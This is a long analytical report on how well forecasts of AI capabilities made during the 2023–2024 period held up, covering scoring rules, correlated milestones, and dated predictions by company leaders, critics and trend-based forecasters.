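# How well calibrated were expectations about AI capabilities in the 2023 to 2024 surge?

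## The surge and how forecasts are scored

In this report, "the surge" means the period from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, to 20 December 2024, when it announced a far stronger system, o3. During the surge, artificial intelligence (AI) went from a specialist subject to one on which researchers, company heads, forecasters and critics all made public predictions. These predictions ranged from odds on the next year's test scores to dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

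Those expectations were well calibrated if the probabilities people stated match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. As of December 2026, some of the predictions have come due and others have decades to run, so a reviewer's choice of which ones to count can determine the result before any scoring is done.

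### From ChatGPT to o3

When OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, it warned that the program sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or made no sense (OpenAI, 2022). Even so, the chatbot soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).

GPT-4, a new version of the language model behind ChatGPT, followed fifteen weeks later, on 14 March 2023. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, wrote of impressive gains alongside some of the old limitations. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reports that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. It also reports that OpenAI's engineers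 had correctly predicted the model's final loss, the error that training reduces, by extrapolating from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They had also correctly extrapolated the pass rate on part of a programming test, but the company wrote that some other capabilities were still hard to predict.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both are good evidence of how seriously many people took the technology, but nobody can score them as forecasts because neither gave a probability that something would happen by a given date.

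By late 2024, parts of the industry had become less optimistic, and there was talk of a plateau. A news report on o3, *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, describes companies and researchers as reckoning with slower progress than in 2023. This report is thin evidence of how widely people held that view, and a general mood can't be scored as a forecast.

OpenAI then announced o3, whose best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1. This benchmark (a fixed set of test problems used to compare AI systems) consists of puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

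Even this apparently clear result shows why forecasting questions need written rules. Suppose someone had given odds in 2023 on an AI system reaching 85% on that test by the end of 2024. The answer would be yes if the higher score counted, but no under the organisers' $10,000 cost limit. ARC Prize later noted that the o3 OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was not the version tested, which would matter if the question had required a public product.

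### Who predicted what, and when

The expectations on record differ mostly in how easily anyone can check them. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, members of the public assign probabilities to questions with written rules, and can revise their forecasts as often as they like until the question closes. Once the outcome is clear, the platform settles the question by those rules, which is called resolving it. Tournament organisers give a fixed group one list of questions to answer by a deadline. The group often includes superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Expert surveys reach many more researchers but usually offer no reward for being right. Executives and critics mostly state their expectations in interviews and essays, in words rather than probabilities.

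Forecasts in that last group are hard to score because they use words instead of stating a probability. For example, on the final day of the surge, ARC Prize wrote that its next test could "potentially" bring o3's score below 30%. The score can be checked against 30%, but "potentially" makes the statement compatible with any result. To score it, a reviewer has to guess the probability the forecaster had in mind, and a hostile reviewer will guess differently from a friendly one.

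The date of a forecast matters more than its form. Much of the commonly quoted evidence about AI forecasts comes from before the surge: the benchmark forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned from the platform Hypermind in 2021, the Forecasting Research Institute's large tournament in 2022, and the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in mid-2022. The evidence from the surge itself consists of the next AI Impacts survey, in late 2023, the forecasts that people entered on platforms during those 25 months, and the dated statements of executives and critics in 2023 and 2024. Later material includes expert panels and revised forecasts from 2025 and 2026.

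Only the middle group of forecasts bears directly on the question. If forecasters in 2022 gave low odds to something that happened in 2024, the surge surprised them, but that doesn't show whether people who had already seen ChatGPT revised their views too little, too much or about right. Forecasts from 2025 onwards have the opposite problem, because the forecasters already knew about o3. The earlier forecasts are still needed as a baseline for measuring how far the surge moved opinion.

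Sorting forecasts by date can be tricky. The report on the 2022 tournament appeared in 2023, so readers can easily mistake its forecasts for a reaction to GPT-4. Questions on forecasting platforms can also stay open across the cutoff date. In a 2023 analysis of its own record on AI, Metaculus scored each question by the average over the whole time it was open, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. If a forecast stood for two years before ChatGPT's release and changed the week after, the score would almost entirely reflect the older forecast. Using the forecast as it stood on a stated day avoids this problem.

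### Calibration, direction and sharpness

Directional bias in AI forecasting means regularly expecting capabilities later than they arrive (expectations too low) or regularly expecting them sooner (too high). A forecaster can be badly calibrated without this bias. Someone who says 90% about things that happen 70% of the time, and 10% about things that happen 30% of the time, is overconfident, but overestimates some probabilities and underestimates others.

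*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of directional bias in 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast probability was between 40% and 59%, it rained 29% of the time. When the probability was 80% or more, it rained half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but they overstated the chance of rain.

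A forecast can be well calibrated and still uninformative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the cardinals apart. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one of the five front-runners became pope, a rate of 20%, yet any user would prefer the second forecast. The first forecast lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of a forecast on few outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, which can be measured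 before the outcome is known, and argues that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A 2023 forecast that AGI might arrive at any time between 2025 and 2100 was unlikely to be proved wrong, but its range was too wide to be much use.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions goes back to that same 1950 paper. The Brier score of one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Reviewers average it over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything costs 0.25 every time. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so scores on the original scale run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.)

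The square is there for a reason. If a forecaster truly believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term remains even when the forecaster is honest and well informed, and it is largest for events with a probability near 50%. A raw Brier score therefore mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same questions.

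A dispute over Metaculus concerned that second term. Critics had called the platform's AI forecasts "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, Metaculus found a score of 0.207 for its users' median forecast and 0.182 for a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. The staff noted that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true chance lay between about 30% and 70%. When they simulated the 64 questions assuming the users' probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair reply to the "near chance" criticism, but as the staff acknowledged, it does not establish that the forecasts were well calibrated. The analysis also appeared in 2023, so most of the forecasts behind it probably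 predate the surge.

The other common measure, the log score, is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Under the log score, the second person's penalty is 50% larger than the first's, and a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty that no later forecasts could offset. This matters for AI because some of the confident statements were that something would not happen. In a comment on the same analysis, a co-author from Metaculus wrote that the worst of the numerical AI forecasts on the platform were overconfident, and that the log score penalized this much more harshly than a Brier-type score did.

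### Reading a percentile

Many AI forecasts give a probability distribution over a quantity, such as a test score on a given date or the year of a milestone. The simplest check is to see where the outcome fell in that distribution. Suppose a forecaster's median for the best score on a benchmark was 60%, and the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to a score above 80%. If the best system then scored 80%, the outcome fell at the forecaster's 95th percentile.

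A single outcome at the 95th percentile is weak evidence of miscalibration, since calibrated forecasters should see one at least that high 5% of the time. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues explain that for an ideal forecaster, outcomes spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. If outcomes crowd into the upper end of benchmark forecasts, the forecasters had a directional bias and expected scores that were too low. If outcomes crowd at both ends, the distributions were too narrow, which is overconfidence, and if they crowd in the middle, the distributions were too wide. Percentiles for dates are read in the opposite direction, because a milestone that arrives at the 5th percentile of someone's distribution over years came earlier than that person expected. A low percentile on a date and a high percentile on a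 test score therefore both mean that progress was faster than the forecaster expected.

An even spread of percentiles is necessary for good forecasting but does not guarantee it. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster who hands each task at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, another always aims too low, and the third is too vague. Every forecast is wrong, but the percentiles are still spread almost perfectly evenly. A crowd of AI enthusiasts and sceptics could pass the test in the same way.

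### Forecasts that are not yet due

Some of the most quoted forecasts are the hardest to score. In the AI Impacts survey of late 2023, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers) was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Hardly anything observed in 2026 could be evidence against that. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better) and a sceptic's 1% forecast gets 0.0001, a gap too small to rank two forecasters on. If HLMI does arrive by then, the survey forecast scores 0.81, but that alone would not show it was miscalibrated, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. For now, the only AGI forecasts that can be tested much are those that give a high probability to arrival in the next few years.

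Researchers had identified this problem before the surge. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts to rate the field's open questions from one to five for importance. How best to validate forecasts received the highest rating, 4.62. The paper left open whether near-term progress can validate a long-range forecast before it resolves. Near-term progress can do so only to the extent that the same beliefs drive a person's near-term and long-range forecasts. Someone can underestimate next year's test scores and still be too optimistic about AGI if high scores turn out to mean less than expected.

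Scoring only the questions that have already resolved can make accurate forecasts look too late. Suppose that in January 2023 a forecaster gave each of a hundred milestones a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the eight years, and that these probabilities were exactly right. By the end of 2026 about twenty of the milestones will have happened, and none will have failed, because no one can declare a failure before 2031. A reviewer who looks only at the resolved questions finds about twenty forecasts of 40%, all of which came true, and wrongly concludes that the forecaster expected the milestones far too late.

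*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect with a simulation of 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. At every check before the last deadline had passed, the perfect forecasts looked systematically too low. The same bias appeared in real data. Among 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions collected in August 2024, only 35 had a deadline still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. The share of such questions could be much larger in a collection of AI milestones, because many of those have deadlines in 2030 or later. Paleka and colleagues found the flaw in a published dataset too, where at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known test set for forecasting programs had resolved before their deadlines.

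A reviewer can avoid this bias by leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. If the forecaster gave a full probability distribution over years, it is better to use the probability it implied that the event would happen by the date of the review, which Lehmann also recommends. In the example above, that probability is 20% by the end of 2026, which matches the twenty successes in a hundred, so the bias disappears.

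Commentary on AI often makes the same mistake informally. A writer lists the most striking advances of the past few years and looks up what forecasters had said about each. The list contains only things that happened, so any probability below 100% looks too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the general rule, which is to group forecasts by the probability stated, never by the outcome, and then count how often the events in each group occurred.

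Rewards push forecasts the other way, because a forecaster who predicts an unscheduled event gets the score and the credit when it happens, which may be early. In *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), Hoga and Lehmann calculate how this affects a forecaster who prefers credit now to credit later. If an event has a true chance of 40%, half of which falls in the early part of the period, and the forecaster values early credit one and a half times as much as late credit, the report that maximises the expected reward is (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.5), or about 45%. They found strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. Platform dates for AI milestones may therefore be somewhat earlier than the forecasters privately believed. The incentive might partly explain a finding that platform forecasts from the surge were too early on the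 questions that have properly come due, but it cannot explain a finding that they were too late.

### Twenty milestones with one cause

Suppose the reviewer has done all this properly and has twenty milestones, each of which a forecaster gave a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2026. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 = 8, but fifteen happen. If the milestones were independent, like twenty separate coin tosses, the count would typically differ from eight by about 2.2, and a calibrated forecaster would see fifteen or more only about once in 600 tries. The natural conclusion is that the forecaster expected the milestones to come later than they did.

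But AI milestones are correlated. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that on 20 December 2024 the system that beat ARC-AGI-1 also scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and reached a rating among roughly the top 200 human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. A forecaster who gave all of these results low odds would have scored badly on all of them the same day, because one system achieved them all.

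A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a new training method is equally likely to work or fail, and each of 20 milestones has a 70% chance of being reached if it works and a 10% chance if it fails. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the method will work correctly gives each milestone a 40% chance. Fifteen or more successes then occur about one time in five. The expected number is eight, but seven, eight or nine successes occur only about once in a hundred tries, because the total is likely to be around fourteen if the method works and around two if it fails.

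Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent tests. For n events with the same probability and a correlation r between every pair, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). In the two-world model r is 0.375, so the twenty milestones are equivalent to about two and a half independent tests.

| Correlation between milestones | Effective number of tests | Typical deviation from 8 | Size of the surplus (15 − 8), in typical deviations |
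|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.375 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between questions, which few people would notice by reading them, removes about two thirds of the evidence. The Metaculus simulation of 64 questions assumed they were independent, so its true margin of error is wider than the staff calculated. Surveys about HLMI are the extreme case, because even thousands of researchers' forecasts will all be scored against a single arrival date.

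Correlation can also make lucky forecasters look skilled. Paleka and colleagues point out that the way to top a ranking is to pick one outcome of the hidden common cause and answer every question as if it were certain. Half of the people who do this will look brilliant. Some of those who seem to have foreseen the surge may have understood AI better, and others may have held one strong opinion that happened to be right. The surge is a single period, so scores from it cannot separate the two groups. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods that do not overlap, with a different hidden cause in each.

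Correlation doesn't make fifteen out of twenty a good result for the forecaster. If the common cause was foreseeable, say because computing power and test scores had been rising together for years, then giving rapid progress only even odds was an error, and the twenty misses are one large miss. Correlation does make it harder to tell that error from bad luck. Misses in the same direction in successive years, or on questions with different causes (test scores, company revenue, the spread of the tools in ordinary work), are much stronger evidence of error than misses on a long list of benchmarks that the same model beat.

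## The view that expectations were too high

The most familiar complaint about the surge is that people expected too much. Critics were mostly responding to the heads of AI companies, who in 2023 and 2024 predicted when machines would match or surpass people, in some cases within a year or two. The critics argued that the systems on sale still made elementary mistakes, that the executives stood to profit if others believed them, and that some of them had a long record of delivering late on their promises.

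### The critics' case

In August 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that almost everyone was making the basic error of treating generative AI (programs that produce text or images) as if it were AGI. Language models made up facts, could not reliably use outside tools such as the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha, and changed from month to month, which made them a poor basis for engineering. Making them larger had helped with some of these problems but not others. Marcus had been complaining about invented facts for 22 years while people kept promising a fix, and he saw no concrete reason to think one was close.

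Marcus thought the tools had some use. He expected programmers to keep using them because programmers can find and correct the errors. But he worried about the policies that governments were basing on the forecasts. The United States had limited China's access to advanced chips, and the wish to develop generative AI quickly was slowing rules to protect consumers. If the technology did not change the world within a decade, he wrote, the country might have risked a war over Taiwan for "a mirage". He declined to give odds for any of this, so his warning is no easier to score than the forecasts he criticized.

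Jennifer Listgarten, a professor at Berkeley, made a narrower argument that is harder to dismiss, in a letter to *Nature Biotechnology* that Marcus quoted in April 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had greatly improved predictions of protein shapes. Listgarten called this a fantastic feat, but said the problem was arguably the only one in biology, and possibly in all of science, that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully. She expected chatbots to become very useful for working through scientific literature, but not to become scientists themselves "anytime soon". If she was right about AlphaFold2, anyone who extrapolated from it to science in general was bound to expect too much.

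Marcus attributed the early dates to financial incentives. He wrote in 2023 that everyone in the industry would probably like the public to believe that AGI was imminent, because that belief drove share prices and start-up valuations. He returned to the point after an investment conference in Riyadh on 29 October 2024. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI, had said there that AI was getting ten times better every year. Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, had said that an AI 10,000 times smarter than humans would come in 2035 and would take $9 trillion of capital. Marcus noted that Musk had named no measure for the tenfold improvement and that Son's multiple had no real meaning. He added that investors who manage other people's money had little reason to object, since they typically collect 2% of whatever they invest, which would be $180 billion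 on $9 trillion, whether or not the investment pays off.

Other commentators at the time made similar points about fundraising. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk was raising billions for xAI when he spoke in Riyadh. A month earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published an essay about the coming of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *An AI Call to Arms*, M.G. Siegler asked whether Altman had timed the essay to a funding round of more than $6 billion, though he also considered more ordinary explanations, such as a recent product launch or free time.

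In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) compared the forecast with his earlier promises. Musk had said for years that self-driving Teslas were coming soon. He had planned to fly to Mars by 2024, a date that had since moved to 2029, and Tesla's Cybertruck had arrived more than two years late. Marcus added Musk's October 2019 promise of a million robotaxis within a year.

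### What the leaders actually said

Other people left out the conditions on several of these forecasts when they repeated them. Marcus wrote in August 2023 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had projected AGI in two to three years. He probably meant an interview from the same month. According to the transcript in Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said only that in two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He added that a slowdown for safety reasons could prevent this, and that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

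Jensen Huang's forecast of AGI within five years also came with a definition. Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia, whose market value reached $2 trillion on the day he spoke. Nellis (2024), in *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, reports that by AGI he meant AI that could pass human tests, and that he thought it might be much further away by other definitions. At the time, AI could pass the bar exam but struggled with a gastroenterology exam. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence*, he suggested that a program could qualify as AGI by doing about eight percent better than most people on such tests.

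By contrast, Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, attached no conditions to his forecast. According to Goldman Sachs's published account of a symposium it hosted in 2023, he said there would be no programmers in five years. He also compared current AI to a talented intern with a bad memory and predicted that dyslexia would be "solved" in the next few years.

Three statements by Musk date from the surge. Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024) contains the one from March 2024. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* quotes the April one at length, and BusinessLIVE (2024) has a slightly looser version from the same interview, in which Musk also said that the electricity supply was holding AI back. New Atlas transcribed the Riyadh remarks. Altman's sentence is in Morris's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024),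 and Amodei's second forecast is in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

The table below marks a statement as too vague to score if it has no usable measure or if the speaker said only that something could or might happen.

| Who and when | Prediction | Hedges and conditions | Due | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, 2023 | "There's no programmers in five years" | None | 2028 | Open |
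| Amodei, August 2023 | After an hour's talk, "basically like a generally well educated human", in two or three years | "Could happen"; no slowdown for safety | August 2025 to August 2026 | Too vague to score, though it arguably happened |
| Huang, 1 March 2024 | On any list of tests, AI will "do well on every single one" in five years | "I'm guessing"; AGI in other senses may be much further off | March 2029 | Open |
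| Musk, March 2024 | "smarter than any single human next year" | "Probably" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | "smarter than all humans combined" by 2029 | "Probably" | 2029 | Open |
| Musk, 8 April 2024 | "smarter than any one human" around the end of next year | "My guess"; "probably"; elsewhere in the interview, "within two years" | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Missed |
| Altman, September 2024 | "superintelligence in a few thousand days" | "It is possible"; "it may take longer" | 2030 to 2038, if "a few" is two to five | Too vague to score |
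| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | It could also take much longer | No latest date | Too vague to score |
| Musk, 29 October 2024 | AI can do "anything that any human can do" in a year or two | "Possibly" | October 2026 | Too vague to score, and it did not happen |
| Son, 29 October 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than humans | No measure given | 2035 | Too vague to score |

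The only predictions that clearly failed were Musk's. The best evidence against them comes from Amodei, a rival with every reason to announce success early. In January 2026, a few weeks after Musk's first deadline, Amodei still thought that what he calls powerful AI might be one to two years away (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei's 2023 statement does not count as met, even though by the summer of 2026 the public could talk for an hour with models that came across as at least that well educated. He said only that this "could" happen, so he would not have been wrong if it hadn't. A reviewer who credits such statements when they come true and discards them when they don't will make any speaker look accurate. Musk's statement likewise does not count as a third miss, because he said "possibly".

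Amodei's 2024 forecast was vague about when powerful AI would arrive, but it clearly defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, so he did not make the target easier. Some of the forecast has come true. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Scoring the rest of the forecast would require an agreed test for each part, including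 the novels.

The ten statements don't amount to a measurement of calibration because none of them includes a probability. Musk's "probably" might mean 55%, which would give his miss a Brier score of 0.30, or 90%, which would give it 0.81. His March and April statements also concern the same event, so they count as one test. The closest thing to a probability is in Amodei's 2023 interview, where he discussed a separate warning that AI might help people carry out large-scale biological attacks within two or three years. He said that it wasn't certain and "could be 50-50". That estimate is hard to resolve because he was talking about a potential danger, not about an attack taking place.

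The table is also a poor sample of what company leaders believed. Its statements are well known because they were startling, which is also why reporters and critics repeated them. In the 2023 interview, Amodei also said that specific abilities are very hard to predict, that progress could "hit a wall tomorrow", although he thought it unlikely, and that he distrusted precise mathematical forecasts of how AI would speed up its own development. Those remarks did not make headlines. To find out whether leaders as a group expected too much, a researcher would have to choose the leaders first and then collect every dated statement they made, including the unremarkable ones. The table does show that one very prominent leader made a prediction that did not come true by the date he gave, and that most of the others hedged theirs.

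### Motive and accuracy

If the argument from money is right, people will give earlier dates when they have something to sell, and Musk's record fits this. In 2022, before the surge, his date for AGI was 2029, and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet $500,000 against it (Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). By April 2024 he was seeking billions from investors for xAI, at a valuation of up to $18 billion, and his date had become about four years earlier.

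But GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, and Musk cited an easing chip shortage. His circumstances and the evidence changed at the same time, so we can't tell from his case which one led him to change the date. He also had a financial interest in 2022, because Tesla was already selling cars on the promise that they would drive themselves.

Amodei fits the salesmanship theory less well. He gave two to three years for a chatbot that sounds educated, and the same horizon for the biological danger he had described to the US Senate the week before the interview. Such a warning invites regulation and isn't an obvious way to attract customers. In his 2024 essay he explained that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of powerful AI partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists, and he thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". A warning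 about how powerful a product will be may also advertise it, but if cheerful and gloomy forecasts both count as salesmanship, no forecast could be evidence against the theory.

Critics have interests too. Marcus has publicly doubted neural networks since 2001 and writes a newsletter that readers pay for. Neither these interests nor Musk's fundraising shows which of them was right. Once a forecast's date has passed, the outcome is much better evidence than the forecaster's motive. Before then, there is little else to go on, so a motive is a good reason to discount the forecast. This applies most to the forecasts by Huang and Mostaque that are still open.

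Money could also matter more subtly, by loosening the definition of AGI until the forecast comes true. At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that AGI would not arrive that year, and that people would keep weakening the definition or try to put it in financial terms. He was right on both counts. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Few AI researchers accept this definition, according to Fortune (2026), and Huang used a different one in 2024, based on tests. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, according to a dated list of such statements kept by Glenn Lockwood. Forecasters can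 avoid admitting they were wrong if they change the definition afterwards or drop the term.

### How much a slipped date proves

A forecaster can keep pushing back a predicted date without acting in bad faith. If an event has the same chance of arriving every month, the expected wait stays the same for as long as it hasn't arrived. Someone whose median is two years in 2024 will, half of the time, have to say "two years" again in 2026. Repeated misses are stronger evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster of this kind would see two such dates in a row pass without the event one time in four, three one time in eight, and five about one time in thirty.

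Years of promises about self-driving Teslas look bad by this standard, and someone who discounted Musk's AI forecast because of them would have been right. The AGI dates have been revised far fewer times. The surge lasted only 25 months, which left little time for dates to slip, and Musk's mostly moved earlier. It went from 2029 to the end of 2025, and then in Riyadh to "possibly" as late as October 2026, a delay of ten months at most. Amodei used one definition throughout, and his earliest date went from some time in 2026 to about January 2027, a slip of roughly a year or less over the fifteen months between his two essays. He has gotten closer to his target only slowly, but a single slip in an earliest possible date is weak evidence of anything.

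The argument is therefore strong evidence against Musk's predictions but weak evidence against the industry's. It also relies on products such as cars and rockets, which have to be manufactured and approved by regulators as well as function properly. Musk's AI forecast was about what the whole field could achieve, which delays at his own company would not necessarily have slowed.

### The size of the miss

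The passing of Musk's date doesn't show how far off he was, and neither do the bets that critics offered him. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the April 2024 forecast, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk never replied. One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market, where the odds were 93% that Musk wouldn't accept. Marcus thought Musk was wise not to, because the sceptics needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. They would have won whether AI had stopped improving altogether in 2024 or had caught up with people in everything but screenwriting.

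Marcus listed tasks that he seriously doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. They included physical tasks, such as making breakfast in a stranger's kitchen or riding a mountain bike along a forest trail, and mental ones, from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He allowed that AI might manage some of them in time. OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium Prize problem about nine months after his deadline. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and one proof doesn't show a general ability to do science. Still, if something happens in September, a forecast that it would happen by the previous December was much closer than a forecast that it was decades away. A reviewer who only counts hits and misses at the December deadline would penalise the first forecast and overlook the error in the second.

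Todd's reply to the critics is about exactly this. Reviewing forecasts in October 2026, he concluded that company leaders had been too optimistic, but "only a little". Someone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. His review covers roughly the previous eighteen months, so it does not test what anyone said during the surge. Todd isn't a neutral judge either, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he now thinks his own figures were too cautious. (He found that most other groups had expected too little, which is the opposite complaint.)

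A claim made after the surge illustrates the rule. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the 90% figure was not yet true even on the charitable reading that he meant only Anthropic's code. By January 2026, ten months after the prediction, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The technology blogger John Gruber had put the claim in his calendar expecting to laugh at it, but when the year was up he decided in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei hadn't been exactly right but had mainly been too glib. For Anthropic's own code, then, the prediction came true within Todd's range. The Anthropic figure doesn't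 show whether it came true for the world's code, which is what most people would have taken Amodei to mean.

Amodei's own assessment is similar. Talking to Patel again in 2026, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have foreseen the direction that coding took. According to another Fortune article (2026), he was largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive but less accurate about their effects. These assessments are favourable, but an error of one or two years in a forecast of two or three years is between a third and all of the forecast period.

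That proportion matters for the dates from the surge, because Todd's rule could mean that leaders' promises run up to a year late or that they take up to three times as long as stated. The two readings give the same result for a six-month claim but different results for longer ones. In April 2024, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human in about 21 months. That should happen by the end of 2026 under the first reading, but could take until the middle of 2029 under the second. Musk had named 2029 before the surge began.

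## The view that expectations were too low

Todd concluded in his review that almost everyone except company leaders had expected slower progress than occurred, including people who took AI very seriously. He based this on forecasts from 2025, after the surge had ended. For the surge itself, the best-known evidence is a pair of essays that extended past trends to make predictions their writers knew most readers would find hard to believe.

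### Two forecasts from trend lines

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the 2021 benchmark forecasts, tried to describe the language models of 2030. He wrote that people tend to forecast by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, and that this underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. He preferred to extrapolate from the past rate of improvement and then look for reasons it might slow down or speed up.

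Steinhardt expected the models of 2030 to be better than people at coding, hacking and mathematics, but he wrote down a test only for mathematics. Someone would pick five random theorems from the Electronic Journal of Combinatorics and give them to the model and to the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. He gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more of them than the median professor, and faster than most. He guessed that a model could work for several human-equivalent days before a person had to reset or redirect it. He was less confident about robots, and gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale replica of a Ferrari.

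Steinhardt's most startling number was 1.8 million years. He estimated that a company in 2030 could get that much human-speed work from its model using only as much computing power as it had used for training. For GPT-3, released in 2020, the figure was about 3,400 years. Steinhardt projected that the computing power used in training runs would grow about 33,000-fold by 2030. Under the standard scaling law, the computing power needed to run a model rises only with the square root of the computing power used to train it, so the 3,400 years would grow by √33,000, or about 180 times. He multiplied by another four because GPT-3 had been larger than was efficient, which gives about 2.5 million years, and then lowered the estimate because training text might run short. He gave a 50% chance that the answer would fall between 0.4 and 10 million years. Unlike the executives, he gave ranges and probabilities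 that reviewers will be able to score.

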